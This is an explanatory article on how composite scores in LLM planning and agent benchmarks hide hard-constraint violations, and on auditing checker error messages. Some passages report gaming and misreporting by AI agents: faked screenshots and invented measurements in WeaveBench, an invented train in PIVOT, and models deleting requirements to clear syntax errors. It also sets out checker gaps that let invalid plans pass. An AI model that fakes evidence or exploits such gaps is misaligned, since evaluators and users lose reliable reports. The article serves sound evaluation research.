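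For GPT-5.2-high, the averages also set a lower limit on how many plans scored above 0.8 despite failing at least one dimension. There are about 92 failed dimensions per 100 plans. Counting one failure for each of those 48.3 plans leaves about 44. A plan needs three failures beyond its first to fall below 0.8, so the remaining 44 can bring fewer than 15 plans below that score. At least 33 plans in 100 must therefore have scored above 0.8 and failed at least one dimension. For Claude-4.6-Opus, at most 19 plans in 100 did so, and the averages are consistent with none.

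None of this explains why one model's failures cluster more than the other's. Zhang and colleagues observe that small mistakes can spread across the days of a longer trip, which can make a plan fail on several dimensions at once. A model that corrects isolated slips but not deeper mistakes would also produce this pattern, though the leaderboard's averages cannot confirm that explanation.

The shopping tasks show no reversal. The "match score" is the share of required products that the model put in the cart, while case accuracy requires the whole cart to match. GPT-5.2-high had a match score of 88.4 and a case accuracy of 61.4, a gap of 27 points. Claude-4.6-Opus had a similar gap of 29 points, with scores of 85.3 and 56.2. The answer key also affects these figures. Between January and March, Zhang and colleagues changed several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers to others, and GPT-5.2-high's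 case accuracy rose from 54.2 to 61.4.

### LifePlanner and the choice of component

The size of a reported gap also depends on which partial score is compared with the plan-level rate. *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 667 requests about places and trips in one urban area, with map data and about 200,000 social media posts and comments. The requests range from single lookups to tasks that require a model to combine evidence from several searches with the user's constraints and preferences.

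An answer passes if a panel of language models gives it more than 0.9 for the constraints that fixed rules can't fully capture, and if it gets full marks on every other measure that applies. The averages for all models on the hardest level were:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| The chosen places have the required attributes | 80.8% |
| Constraints judged by language models | 65.2% |
| Overlap with the correct set of places | 55.0% |
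| Route length or time matches the reference | 47.6% |
| Places are in the right order | 44.7% |
| **Answers that pass** | **40.2%** |

The gap is about 40 points when measured against the attribute score, but less than five when measured against the score for the order of places. Neither comparison is quite fair, because some measures apply only to certain kinds of task. Still, someone who saw only the attribute score would think the answers were much better than they are.

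The average also hides large differences between tasks. GLM-5.1 passed 94.3% of the hardest questions about particular places but 25.7% of the hardest trip designs. GPT-5.4 did best on those trip designs, passing 28.6%. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to incomplete searches, badly aimed queries and poor handling of several constraints at once, and less to invented facts.

### Does the gap change which system looks best?

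A large gap between two measures can still leave systems in nearly the same order. For the 22 entries on DeepPlanning's March leaderboard, the rank correlation between travel composite and travel case accuracy works out at about 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The top six are the same on both measures, and the only change in their order is that the top two, GPT-5.2-high and Claude-4.6-Opus, swap places. Someone using the composite would therefore have chosen correctly between a strong model and a weak one, but not between the top two.

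In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar agreement with newer models. Their 77 tasks include planning trips, comparing products and preparing documents with information from the live web. Each task has about four components, such as a table or a recommendation, and a language model scores each one from 1 to 5. A task passes if its overall score, a weighted average of the component scores, reaches 85% and no component scores below 3.

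Huang and colleagues tested systems that combine a language model with an agent program, the software that lets the model use tools. In their main comparison of 19 systems, mean score and pass rate had a rank correlation of 0.90, but their values were far apart. Even the two best systems, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, passed only 54.55% of the tasks.

Some systems also ranked very differently on the two measures. GPT-6 Sol, run with the agent program Qwen Code, came seventeenth by mean score but eighth by pass rate. Clustering probably explains this too. The system scored at least 75% on 52% of its tasks, a larger share than six of the systems with higher mean scores, so it must have done very badly on some of its other tasks.

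Changing the cutoff had a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 75% to 95%, the share of passing runs fell from 53.9% to 7.4%. The ranking barely changed up to a cutoff of 90%, where its correlation with the original ranking was 0.94. At 95%, the correlation fell to 0.87.

Their results also offer some evidence that a high average rarely hides a bad component. Only five more of the 1,463 runs passed when they removed the rule that no component may score below 3. But this is partly because the tasks have so few components and such a high cutoff that the average already rejects most runs with a very low component score. On a task with four equally weighted components, a single score of 2 lowers the overall score to exactly 85% even if the other three are perfect, and a score of 1 makes the task fail. The average doesn't provide this check in DeepPlanning, where each commonsense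 dimension is worth only a sixteenth of the composite.

A component's score can still hide a violation. EverydayBench uses code to test explicit limits, such as a cap on monthly rent, but the language model that scores the component determines how much a failed test counts. Huang and colleagues chose this because some findings are trivial, such as a cited web page failing to load. The same rule could let a flat above the rent cap pass if the model gave the violation little weight.

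*LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies several scoring formulas to the same results. Its benchmark has eight models generate instructional videos for 204 laboratory tasks, rather than plans, but the scoring problem is much the same. A "core" score combines four qualities, such as whether the actions are correct and the physics plausible. The overall score multiplies the core score by 1 if the video meets every critical requirement, by 0.5 if it misses one, and by 0 if it misses more. A video that shows something unsafe or breaks the continuity of the scene also gets 0. A stricter version gives no credit to a video that misses any critical requirement.

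| Model | Core score (rank) | Overall score (rank) | Strict score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 | 81.0 (1) | 44.4 (3) | 38.3 (3) |
| MiniMax H3 | 79.8 (2) | 46.3 (1) | 40.3 (1) |
| Seedance 2.0 | 78.7 (3) | 45.1 (2) | 39.1 (2) |
| Wan 2.2 | 68.0 (4) | 25.9 (4) | 20.4 (4) |
| LTX 2.3 | 66.0 (5) | 22.1 (6) | 17.4 (6) |
| Cosmos3 Super | 65.2 (6) | 22.8 (5) | 18.8 (5) |
| LingBot Video | 64.9 (7) | 19.5 (7) | 13.3 (8) |
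| Cosmos3 Nano | 63.0 (8) | 19.4 (8) | 15.9 (7) |

Moving from the core score to the overall score lowers every result by more than 30 points and drops the top model to third place. The strict rule lowers results by another four to six points and changes the order of only the last two models. In both cases, the same three models stay well ahead of the rest. Their order is less certain because they are within about two points of each other, and Fu and colleagues found that the ranking could change with another set of generated videos.

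For some models, the choice of judge affected scores more than the strict formula did. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned the scores in the table. When people judged the same videos, LTX 2.3's overall score dropped from 22.1 to 3.0, a much larger change than the strict formula made.

These comparisons support using a composite score to separate strong systems from weak ones. They give much less support for using it to choose between close competitors, and none for taking a score of 85 to mean that 85% of the plans are usable.

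### When a failed plan is still usable

The plan-level rate can make hard-constraint violations look more common than they are, because a plan can fail without breaking a hard constraint. TravelPlanner fails a plan for repeating a restaurant. DeepPlanning fails one for too little variety in meals or attractions, or for a museum visit shorter than the recommended minimum. Even some of its personal requirements are ones many travellers would give up, such as eating at the highest-rated restaurant nearby.

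The shopping tasks are stricter still. Each has a single correct cart, often the cheapest combination of products and coupons. A cart that costs slightly more fails, even if it contains everything the user needs and stays within the budget.

This makes DeepPlanning's case accuracy a poor estimate of how many plans are feasible. Suppose that diversity is the only soft dimension and that every personal requirement is hard. The share of feasible plans is lowest, and equals the case accuracy, if every imperfect plan breaks a hard constraint. It is highest, and equals the personal score, if plans that meet the personal requirements fail on nothing except diversity. The feasible share could therefore be anywhere from 35.0% to 83.3% for GPT-5.2-high and from 61.5% to 80.3% for Claude-4.6-Opus. The upper extremes are unlikely, but because the ranges overlap, the leaderboard alone cannot prove that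 Claude-4.6-Opus wrote more feasible plans.

Pass rates for individual constraints narrow the range a great deal. Xie and colleagues published them for GPT-4-Turbo on TravelPlanner. When the model was given the information it needed, it repeated a restaurant in roughly 10% of its plans and never repeated an attraction. Even if those plans had no other commonsense fault, ignoring repeated restaurants would raise the share of plans that passed every commonsense check only from 15.2% to about 26%. At least 74% of its plans still failed another commonsense check, most often a hotel's minimum stay.

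## How are error messages used to find violations behind a high score?

A constraint's pass rate shows how often plans break it, but not which plans do. An evaluator who has kept the checkers' error messages can see which constraints each high-scoring plan failed, and can tell the trip with a repeated restaurant from the trip that costs $220 too much.

### What a useful message contains

For the couple's train trip, a full message about the budget would have six fields:

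| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Check 8, total cost |
| Type | Hard |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Observed value | $1,720 |
| Permitted value | At most $1,500 |
| Place in the plan | Whole trip: trains $620, hotel $480, meals $390, admissions $150, local transport $80 |

A bare "fail" would be just as accurate, but the same word would fit a plan that visits one restaurant twice.

The budget constraint needs the same identifier in every plan so that software can count how many plans went over budget. The evaluator has to record whether the constraint is hard, because the result of a check doesn't show this.

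The observed and permitted values in an error message show how large the breach is, which helps a reader judge whether a cheaper hotel would fix it. They can also expose a mistake in the checker. Xu and colleagues' sample code passes a trip of up to $3,000 on a $2,000 budget. It would print "permitted: $3,000", and a reader could see that this doesn't match the budget in the request.

Readers can find a violation more easily when the error message gives its location in the plan. For a visit to a closed museum, the location is one line of one day. A budget violation has no single location, so the message has to list the items in the sum.

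Checkers should record passed checks as well as failed ones. If they record only failures, an evaluator cannot tell a passed check from one that never ran.

### What plan validators report

Automated planning researchers have had programs that produce such messages for more than twenty years. The best known is VAL, which checks plans written in PDDL. Its developers built it for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL simulates a plan from its starting state. Before each action, it tests the preconditions, the facts that must be true for the action to begin. At the end, it tests whether the plan has reached its goals.

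Of the three levels of output that Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe in *VAL*, the default reports only that the plan failed, and a more detailed one names the action that failed. They considered the action's name of limited use too, because an action can have many preconditions and fail on just one. Their example is a factory machine that cannot start processing simply because nobody has switched it on.

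The third level, called repair advice, gives the unmet condition itself. If the condition compares numbers, VAL adds their current values. If several conditions are unmet, VAL shows whether the planner must fix all of them or only one. Repair advice also covers invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout an action, such as a battery staying above its minimum charge. For these, VAL reports the periods in which the condition holds.

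*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) sorts VAL's messages about plans into three kinds: an action at a given step has an unmet precondition, the plan misses a goal, or an action has an invalid parameter. All three are hard failures by definition, so the messages don't need to be labeled as hard or soft. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a system that still uses VAL to find syntax errors in planning files, with line numbers.

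Even a precise error message can name an action that didn't cause the violation. In *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, Howey, Long and Fox (2005) applied VAL to plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2. When they ran one plan with a nearly empty battery, the message named the first action, generating solar power at time 1, which had the minimum-charge condition. The actual cause was that the instruments were drawing power too early in the day, before the battery had recharged.

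A validator can also return more than one verdict on a plan. In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) distinguishes sound plans, which can run; valid plans, which also reach the goal; and optimal plans, which reach it at the lowest cost. He considered using VAL, but it did not support the PDDL features he needed. On solvable problems, Llama-3.1-405B wrote sound plans 91% of the time, valid plans 85% of the time and optimal plans 69% of the time. So about 16% of its plans were valid but not optimal. A checker that returned only "optimal" or "not optimal" would have grouped them with the 15% that were invalid.

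### The audit, step by step

With messages of this kind, an evaluator can audit a set of scores as follows:

1. Keep every message together with the plan it describes and that plan's score.
2. Fix the score at which a plan counts as good, before reading any messages, and select the plans that reach it.
3. List the selected plans that failed at least one hard constraint. These have hidden violations.
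4. Divide their number by the number of selected plans.
5. Count the affected plans separately for each constraint.
6. Rank the systems again, treating the plans on the list as failures.
7. Check a sample by hand, including plans that have no hard-constraint message.

The order of the first three steps matters because an evaluator who chooses the threshold after seeing the messages can make the share of hidden violations look larger or smaller. The third step is impossible if the evaluator has kept only the scores.

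### A worked example with 200 plans

In this invented example, four systems, W, X, Y and Z, each write 50 plans for trips like the couple's. An evaluator scores every plan on the same ten equally weighted checks and counts it as good if it scores 0.8 or more, which 140 of the 200 plans do. Of those 140, 42 have at least one error message about a hard constraint, so the share with hidden violations is 42/140, or 30%.

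Another batch of plans from the same systems would give a somewhat different share. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, shows how different it might be:

```
p = 42/140 = 0.30     n = 140     z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                      = 0.305
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.075
```

The interval of 23% to 38% assumes that the plans are independent. If all four systems answered the same 50 requests, one request with a very tight budget could cause all four to exceed it, and the real uncertainty would be larger. The evaluator could then estimate that uncertainty by resampling whole requests instead of single plans.

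Next comes the breakdown by constraint. A plan that scores 0.8 can fail two checks, so some plans appear in more than one row.

| Hard constraint | Good plans that break it | Of these, plans that break no other hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 22 | 18 |
| Time between stops | 11 | 5 |
| Opening hours | 9 | 4 |
| Overlapping activities | 6 | 3 |
| Checks 1 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **51 violations in 42 plans** | **33** |

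The last column better shows what needs fixing. If the systems kept to the budget without causing other violations, 18 more plans would become feasible. Respecting all opening hours would make only four more feasible, because the other five plans with a closed museum also violate another hard constraint.

The last table ranks the systems before and after the audit.

| System | Plans that score 0.8 or more | With a hidden violation | Remaining good plans | New rank |
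|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 42 | 20 | 22 | 3 |
| X | 38 | 8 | 30 | 1 |
| Y | 34 | 9 | 25 | 2 |
| Z | 26 | 5 | 21 | 4 |

System W falls from first place to third because almost half of its good plans break a hard constraint. X leads W by 30 plans to 22, out of 50 each, but the new order is uncertain because the 95% interval for this 16-percentage-point difference runs from about −3 to 35 points.

The flagged plans have to stay in the denominator. If they were deleted, W would have 22 good plans out of 30, or 73%, and X would have 30 out of 42, or 71%. W would be back in first place because 20 of its failures would no longer be counted.

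The remaining 98 good plans are the only feasible plans in the set. A plan that scores below 0.8 has failed at least three checks, and only two of the ten checks are soft, so it must have broken a hard constraint. With more soft checks, a feasible plan could score below 0.8, and the evaluator would need to look for usable plans below the threshold too.

So far the evaluator has trusted the checkers. Suppose a person now reads 20 of the 42 flagged plans and 30 of the 98 others, without knowing which were flagged. She finds that two of the 20 flagged plans are fine, perhaps because the budget checker counted a museum ticket twice, and that three of the 30 others break a hard constraint without triggering an error message. At those rates, about 38 of the 42 flagged plans and about 10 of the 98 others have a real violation. The estimate rises from 42 plans to about 48, or 34% of the good plans.

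The plans without error messages are a larger source of uncertainty. She found three failures in a sample of 30, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 26%, or 3 to 25 of the 98 plans. Even if she had found none, the rate could still have been around 10%. An audit that samples only flagged plans can find false alarms but not missed violations.

An evaluator can also run known good plans through the checkers, in which case any error message must come from a fault in the rules. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses VAL this way to find mistakes in a language model's descriptions of planning problems.

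### Sorting wrong plans by hand

*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) includes an audit of this kind. The benchmark has 1,000 planning problems in Bangla about everyday matters in Bangladesh, such as clinic appointments, ferry journeys and the distribution of relief rice. Each solvable problem has exactly one correct answer, fixed by its constraints, objectives and tie-breaking rule. A reply earns credit only if it matches that answer.

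This scoring gives no partial credit, so a high score for a single plan cannot hide a violation. Masud and colleagues instead looked for usable plans among those that scored zero. They sorted wrong plans into three groups: those that break a hard constraint, those that are feasible but do worse on the stated objective, and those that differ from the correct answer only in a tie-break or an output convention. Because the constraints are written in Bangla prose, one of the researchers checked each plan against the problem by reading it.

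| Plans | Hard violation | Worse objective | Failed tie-break or convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases printed as illustrations | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, sample of 50 from 522 wrong plans | 49 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, all 6 wrong plans | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The ten printed cases mix two very different models, seven from Qwen3.5-2B and three from GPT-6.1 Sol, so their 70% figure doesn't describe either model. Wrong plans from Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, were nearly always unusable (49 out of 50, with a 95% interval from about 90% to almost 100% if the 50 are treated as a simple random sample). One of its routes cost 3,700 taka when the limit was 2,100, and another plan seated 3,300 exam candidates when there were 3,000.

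GPT-6.1 Sol's failures were milder. Four of its six wrong plans met every hard constraint. One of these spent 6,960 taka on transport when 6,925 would have been enough, and another scheduled a check for a later working day than necessary. The other two wrong plans broke hard constraints. One started an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test instead of the required 45, and the other had a team return at 20:50 for a 20:30 deadline. Six plans are too few to establish a rate for strong models in general, but they show that a plan marked "wrong" may contain an unsafe appointment or may only waste 35 taka.

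On a problem with no solution, GPT-6.1 Sol also proposed a plan that went one taka over the budget of 61,799 taka, but it gave the total as 60,300. A checker that made the mistake Madmoni and colleagues warn against, relying on the stated total, would have passed the plan.

### Records that show each deduction

When a language model does the grading, there may be no numbers to compare, so the error message has to include other evidence. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are language models that act on a computer by themselves, on 114 long tasks such as repairing a web server or editing a document. The tasks are not plans, but their grading records are a good example for an audit to follow.

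The judge is a language model with tools for opening files and images. It first splits the specification of each deliverable into three to eight clauses, and has to preserve words such as "must" and "at least 100". It then marks each clause as satisfied, partly satisfied or false, and attaches a line of evidence, such as a measured value, a line from a file or an observation from a screenshot. It gives evidence for satisfied clauses too, so that a reader can check the credit as easily as the deductions.

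The judge combines the clauses into a score for each deliverable, then combines those scores into eight broader ones. Each broader score comes with reasons that refer to particular deliverables. The saved record contains every level of scoring as well as the final score. If a required clause fails, its deliverable can score at most 0.40, and the scoring rules at the higher levels then keep the whole task below the pass mark of 0.80.

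One published case shows why the layers are worth keeping. An agent had to solve a level of the puzzle game Sokoban and supply screenshots of the result. Its solution was optimal and earned full marks, but low ratings for three deliverables capped the total at 0.70, which on its own might suggest a partly correct solution. The game window had closed before the agent took its screenshots, and two of the three were identical files.

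The judge can also read the log of everything the agent did. When Li and colleagues substituted a judge that saw only the final files, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 33.3% to 53.5%. The extra passes included work with faked screenshots and invented measurements, which the judge had caught when it could read the log. People also reviewed the judge's verdicts, since a quotation makes a verdict easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is right.

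### What a repaired itinerary still gets wrong

Sometimes a score is all that a reader has. Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, present a method that finds where an agent's plan went wrong and rewrites it from that point. They print before-and-after scores for twelve DeepPlanning itineraries, including these three:

| Trip | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou to Shaoxing, 2 days | 0.188 | 0.875 |
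| Urumqi to Shanghai, 4 days | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| Wuhan to Nanjing, 6 days | 0.125 | 0.750 |

These are large improvements, but none of the three plans is perfect. Under the scoring rule that Zhang and colleagues set for DeepPlanning, a plan that misses any personal requirement scores at most 0.5. The repaired plans all score higher, so the repairs must have fixed every missed personal requirement. Each failed commonsense dimension lowers the score by a sixteenth of a point, so a plan scoring 0.875 still fails two dimensions and a plan scoring 0.750 still fails four. Before the repairs, the Shaoxing plan failed five dimensions and the other two plans failed six each.

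Zhang, Popa and colleagues list what was wrong with each original itinerary but not what is still wrong with the new one, and the score only slightly narrows down the remaining failures. The two in the Shaoxing trip could be a lack of variety and a visit shorter than recommended, in which case the traveller could still use the plan. The trips with four failures must each fail at least two of the other six dimensions: route, database, structure, time, opening hours and cost. Those failures could be a hotel that does not exist and a closed museum. They could also be a missing lunch and a mistake in adding up the costs, which might not stop a traveller from using the plan.

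In these three cases, DeepPlanning's own checkers supplied the list of unmet constraints that guided the repair. Running them again on the final plans would have produced error messages identifying any constraints still unmet.

Only one of the twelve repaired itineraries has a perfect score, but eight of the other eleven score above 0.8. When Zhang, Popa and colleagues compare how much computing different methods use, they count an itinerary as solved if it scores at least 0.7. Ten of the eleven imperfect itineraries meet that standard, but a plan can do so while failing half of the commonsense dimensions.

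### Why the number of messages is a poor measure of severity

It is tempting to use the messages themselves as a score and treat a plan with five of them as worse than a plan with one. The original Shaoxing itinerary shows the problem. The agent's search for trains had returned only one, at 16:30, so the agent made up another at 06:40. Zhang, Popa and colleagues trace five violations to this invention:

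- The price of the train was wrong.
- The visit to a scenic area began at 17:35, after it had closed at 17:00.
- The visit lasted 50 minutes instead of at least two and a half hours.
- The times between stops were unrealistic.
- A museum was missing.

The plan for the couple's train trip has only one error message, about its cost, but that error makes the trip impossible, just as a nonexistent train does for the traveller to Shaoxing.

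The error count also depends on how the checker works. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) prints two reports on the same faulty plan for a block-stacking puzzle. One stops at the first error, an unmet precondition at step 3. The other continues and lists two more, an unmet precondition at step 5 and a missed goal. Grouping errors can also change the count. In DeepPlanning, a plan that visits a closed museum and a closed restaurant fails two checkpoints but only one dimension.

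A short list of messages may also understate how much repair a plan needs, because fixing one violation can create another. In one of the Beagle 2 plans, VAL first reported that the lander's microscope would be out of focus and its arm in the wrong position. The repair added a focusing step and, in the next round, an earlier movement of the arm. This created a conflict that was not in the first report: the arm now moved while a camera on it was taking a close-up, which required the arm to stay still. Howey and colleagues' system had to bring the photograph forward by 99 seconds and delay three other actions by 66 seconds before the plan passed.

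For these reasons, the audit above counts plans with at least one hard violation. It can also report the size of each breach, such as $220 over a $1,500 limit, as long as it doesn't add together amounts in different units, such as dollars and minutes.

Counting root causes would be even more informative, but they are hard to locate. Zhang, Popa and colleagues restarted failed runs from successive steps to see how late a model could still recover. In the 20 cases they could label, the error became unavoidable midway through the run in 14, at the first step in four and at the last step in two. However, a single restart per step gave an answer within one step of the majority verdict only 63% of the time.

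## When does a clean error report not mean that the constraint holds?

A clean error report means only that the checker found no violation in the data it received. The plan may have supplied false data, or the checker may have crashed or tested the wrong rule. In the worked example of 200 trips, a person read 30 plans that had no error messages about hard constraints and found that three of them violated one.

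### Constraints met only on paper

A budget check can miss a violation if it relies on prices that the model wrote into the plan. In ChinaTravel, each itinerary lists the cost of every activity, and one of the benchmark's sample checks adds up the listed meal costs and compares the sum with a dining limit of 1,000 yuan. A model could pass that check by entering a 400-yuan dinner as 40 yuan, but the traveller would still have to pay 400.

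Because of this risk, *ChinaTravel* introduces a measure called the Conditional Logical Pass Rate. "Logical" constraints are the user's requirements, such as the dining limit. "Environmental" constraints, of which there are 25, concern the facts of the trip: places must exist in the right city, transport must be available and times must be accurate. The new rate gives credit for user requirements only in plans that pass every environmental check:

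```
                     user constraints passed, counted only in plans
                     that pass every environmental check
conditional rate  =  ----------------------------------------------
                     all user constraints in all plans
```

These are the results of three systems on the 300 easy requests, in per cent:

| System | User constraints passed | Conditional rate | Plans that pass everything |
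|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with GPT-4o | 89.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM-Modulo with GPT-4o | 95.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Search-based planner with DeepSeek-V3 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 52.6 |

ReAct has a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, here with one worked example in its instructions. It met all the user's requirements in 70.6% of its plans, but none of those plans passed every environmental check. The search-based planner looks worst in the first column but is far ahead in the other two.

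ReAct's conditional rate of zero is weak evidence for *ChinaTravel*'s interpretation that the model uses shortcuts to get around constraints. ReAct passed 68.1% of the environmental checks, and if 25 independent checks each passed at that rate, fewer than one plan in 10,000 would pass them all. A plan with correct prices and one closed museum also gets no credit under the conditional rate. To count the plans that met a budget only because their prices were wrong, an evaluator would have to calculate each plan's total with both its stated prices and the real ones.

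### Why the order of checks matters

TravelPlanner's budget checker looks up each flight, hotel and restaurant in the benchmark's database and adds up the prices it finds, ignoring any prices in the plan. It adds nothing for a hotel or restaurant it cannot find, so one with a false name is counted as free.

Several of the other checkers have the same gap. Suppose a couple asks for a trip under $1,500 with no flights, a private room that accepts pets, and at least one Italian meal. The model invents every hotel and restaurant and sends the couple from city to city by train, which the cost code doesn't price. If an evaluator runs only the five checkers for user requirements, they return this:

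| Requirement | What the code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most $1,500 | Adds the prices it finds | Pass, at a total of $0 |
| Pets allowed | Looks for a ban on pets in the hotel's record | Pass |
| Private room | Looks for a different room type in the hotel's record | Pass |
| An Italian meal | Looks for a restaurant whose record lists Italian food | **Fail** |
| No flights | Looks for the word "Flight" in the transport entry | Pass |

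Four of these checks look only for evidence of a breach, and a hotel without a record provides none. The fifth, for the Italian meal, requires evidence that the plan complies. An itinerary with no days gets the same five results, so it would have passed every check if the couple had not asked for Italian food.

TravelPlanner prevents this by ordering its checks. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which describes a planning system tested on the benchmark, explains that a plan automatically fails the user-requirement stage if it leaves out key information or names a place that is not in the database, so both the blank plan and the invented one fail. The budget checker gives misleading results if someone reuses its code without the two checks that should come before it. Researchers still use the benchmark's evaluation rules, for example in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*.

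The order of the checks also changes what a low pass rate means. Xie and colleagues report that when GPT-4-Turbo had to find its own information in 2024, 10.1% of its plans for easy requests passed the budget check. Only 37.4% of the plans passed the check for invented places, and the rest could not pass the budget check whatever they cost, so the low rate does not mean that nine plans in ten were too expensive. At least 27% of the plans eligible for the budget check stayed within the limit.

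A separate verdict for plans that nobody can check would avoid the confusion. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that, besides pass and fail, returns a third verdict when no valid plan is possible with the information found so far.

*Trip+* (2026), another travel benchmark, instead calculates a feasibility score by averaging yes-or-no checks, such as whether places exist and whether the costs add up. A separate score measures the fraction of evaluated hard constraints that the plan passes. Neither score depends on the other, so a plan with an invented hotel might lose only part of its feasibility score. If the budget checker treated unknown hotels as free, the plan could still get full marks for its hard constraints.

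Ordering the checks does not catch every violation. TravelPlanner accepts a restaurant if the name in the plan is part of a name in the database for the right city, but its check for repeated restaurants compares the exact text. A plan could therefore send a couple to "Olive Tree Cafe" on Monday and "Olive Tree" on Tuesday and pass both checks. Shortened names can also distort the total cost, because the budget code uses the price of the first match when a name matches several restaurants.

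The code also leaves out some costs. It adds up transport between cities, meals and lodging, but not admissions, because the database has no prices for attractions. If it priced the couple's original $1,720 train trip, and the hotel and restaurants were in the database, it would count only $480 for the hotel and $390 for meals, a total of $870, which would pass easily.

### Failures without a message

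Each of TravelPlanner's user-requirement checkers returns a verdict and a message, and either can be empty. Four combinations occur:

| Verdict | Message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True | Empty | The plan passed |
| False | Text | The plan broke a rule about rooms, food or transport |
| False | Empty | The plan went over budget |
| Empty | Empty | The user did not set this requirement |

The budget checker never returns a message, even when the plan fails. An evaluator who collects only error messages would miss every budget violation, so the audit has to collect verdicts. It also has to distinguish a false verdict from an empty one, which means that nobody set the requirement. Many programming languages treat an empty value as false in a simple test, so a careless audit would count an unset requirement as a violation.

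Some of the error messages are hard to use. The checkers for house rules and room types stop at the first unsuitable hotel, and their messages don't identify it. A week-long plan with three such hotels gets one message, and replacing the first hotel produces the same message for the second. The cuisine checker reports only one missing cuisine at a time. If a plan includes a flight against the user's wishes, the message is "The transportation should not be no flight." A person can guess what that means, but a model that revises its plan from the message might add another flight.

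Small differences in spelling can also produce a clean report. The checker for a ban on driving looks for "Self-driving" with a capital S, so it passes a plan that contains "self-driving". The cost code ignores capitalization and charges for the same drive.

### Crashes that count as passes

A checker may stop with an exception (an error signal) before it finishes, for example when a plan has text where the code expects a number. Programmers often catch exceptions so that one bad plan does not halt the evaluation of hundreds of others. The bad plan's score then depends on how the code handles the exception.

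ChinaTravel's public evaluation script runs seven groups of environmental checks on each plan and records a 1 for every error. Its results table starts with zeros, which mean "no error". If one group crashes, the script discards the exception, skips the remaining groups and moves on to the next plan, leaving the zeros in place. A plan that crashes the first group therefore counts as passing every environmental check in the constraint-level rate.

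The plan-level rate does not have this fault, because the script adds a plan to the list of passes only after all seven groups have finished, so the two rates can differ widely. In the published results for 154 requests written by people, LLM-Modulo with one of the smaller models produced a plan in the required format 3.24% of the time. Its constraint-level rate for environmental checks was 92.2%, yet no plan passed all of them. If the published figures come from this script, plans in the required format can account for at most 3.24 of those 92.2 points, and the other 89 come from plans that the benchmark could not accept.

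An evaluator can avoid mistaking a crashed check for a clean result by initially setting every entry in the error table to "not checked" instead of zero. If a check crashes, its entry stays "not checked", and the evaluator can decide whether to count it as a failure.

### The plan that the checker reads

When a model writes its plan as prose, the checkers run only on what a parser extracts from it. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to extract the transport, restaurants, attractions and lodging from each plan before running the checkers.

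A parsing mistake can hide a violation from a correct checker. The couple's hotel costs $240 a night for two nights. If the parser records $240 for the whole stay, the trip comes to $1,480 and passes. Any error message from the checker would show correct arithmetic and a total below $1,500. Only a comparison with the original page would reveal the missing night.

Parsers can also cause false alarms. If a parser put the second night's hotel under the wrong day, the plan would appear to leave the couple without a room. VeriTrip avoids the need for a parser by having the planning model submit structured data, but the model may still describe one trip in its prose and enter another in the form.

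### A valid plan for the wrong problem

Software also has to turn the user's request into rules. If the software leaves out a requirement, no checker tests that requirement and no error message appears.

*ChinaTravel* describes a search-based planner in which a language model translates each request into a small programming language. A syntax checker returns any errors, and the model gets up to five rounds to fix them. Syntax errors fell, but with three small models the number of constraints fell too, because the models were removing errors partly by deleting the requirements that contained them. GPT-4o reached zero errors within a few rounds, but wrote about two fewer constraints per request than DeepSeek-V3.

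The planner searches for an itinerary that satisfies every constraint translated from the user's request, so its own checks should find no violations in the result. With DeepSeek-V3, it returned plans for 75.3% of the easy requests, but only 52.6% of the requests got a plan that met all the user's actual requirements. About 30% of the returned plans therefore broke at least one requirement. When the researchers supplied correct translations, only about 9% did, which suggests that translation errors caused most of the violations.

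Grammar alone isn't enough to interpret some requests. "Local cuisine", for example, means Benbang dishes in Shanghai and Beijing dishes in Beijing. When models had to fill in such implied places and cuisines, DeepSeek-V3 was right 76% of the time and GPT-4o 53%. A checker written for the wrong cuisine would run without errors but still accept the wrong restaurants.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, studied the same risk in formal planning. They had GPT-4.1 mini turn descriptions in ordinary language into PDDL problems. Their system accepted a problem only if all of the following held:

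- The problem had correct syntax and fitted the rules of its domain.
- A planning program found a plan for it.
- VAL, the plan validator described earlier, passed that plan.
- A language model acting as a critic agreed that the problem matched the description.

If any check failed, GPT-4.1 mini received the error messages and had up to two more attempts. Rosa and colleagues then compared the accepted problems with reference versions that the system had not seen.

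| Tasks | Accepted | Accepted but different from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| With durations or numerical quantities | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, with a worked example in the prompt | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Simpler tasks from the Planetarium benchmark, with a worked example | 58.3% | 20.0% |

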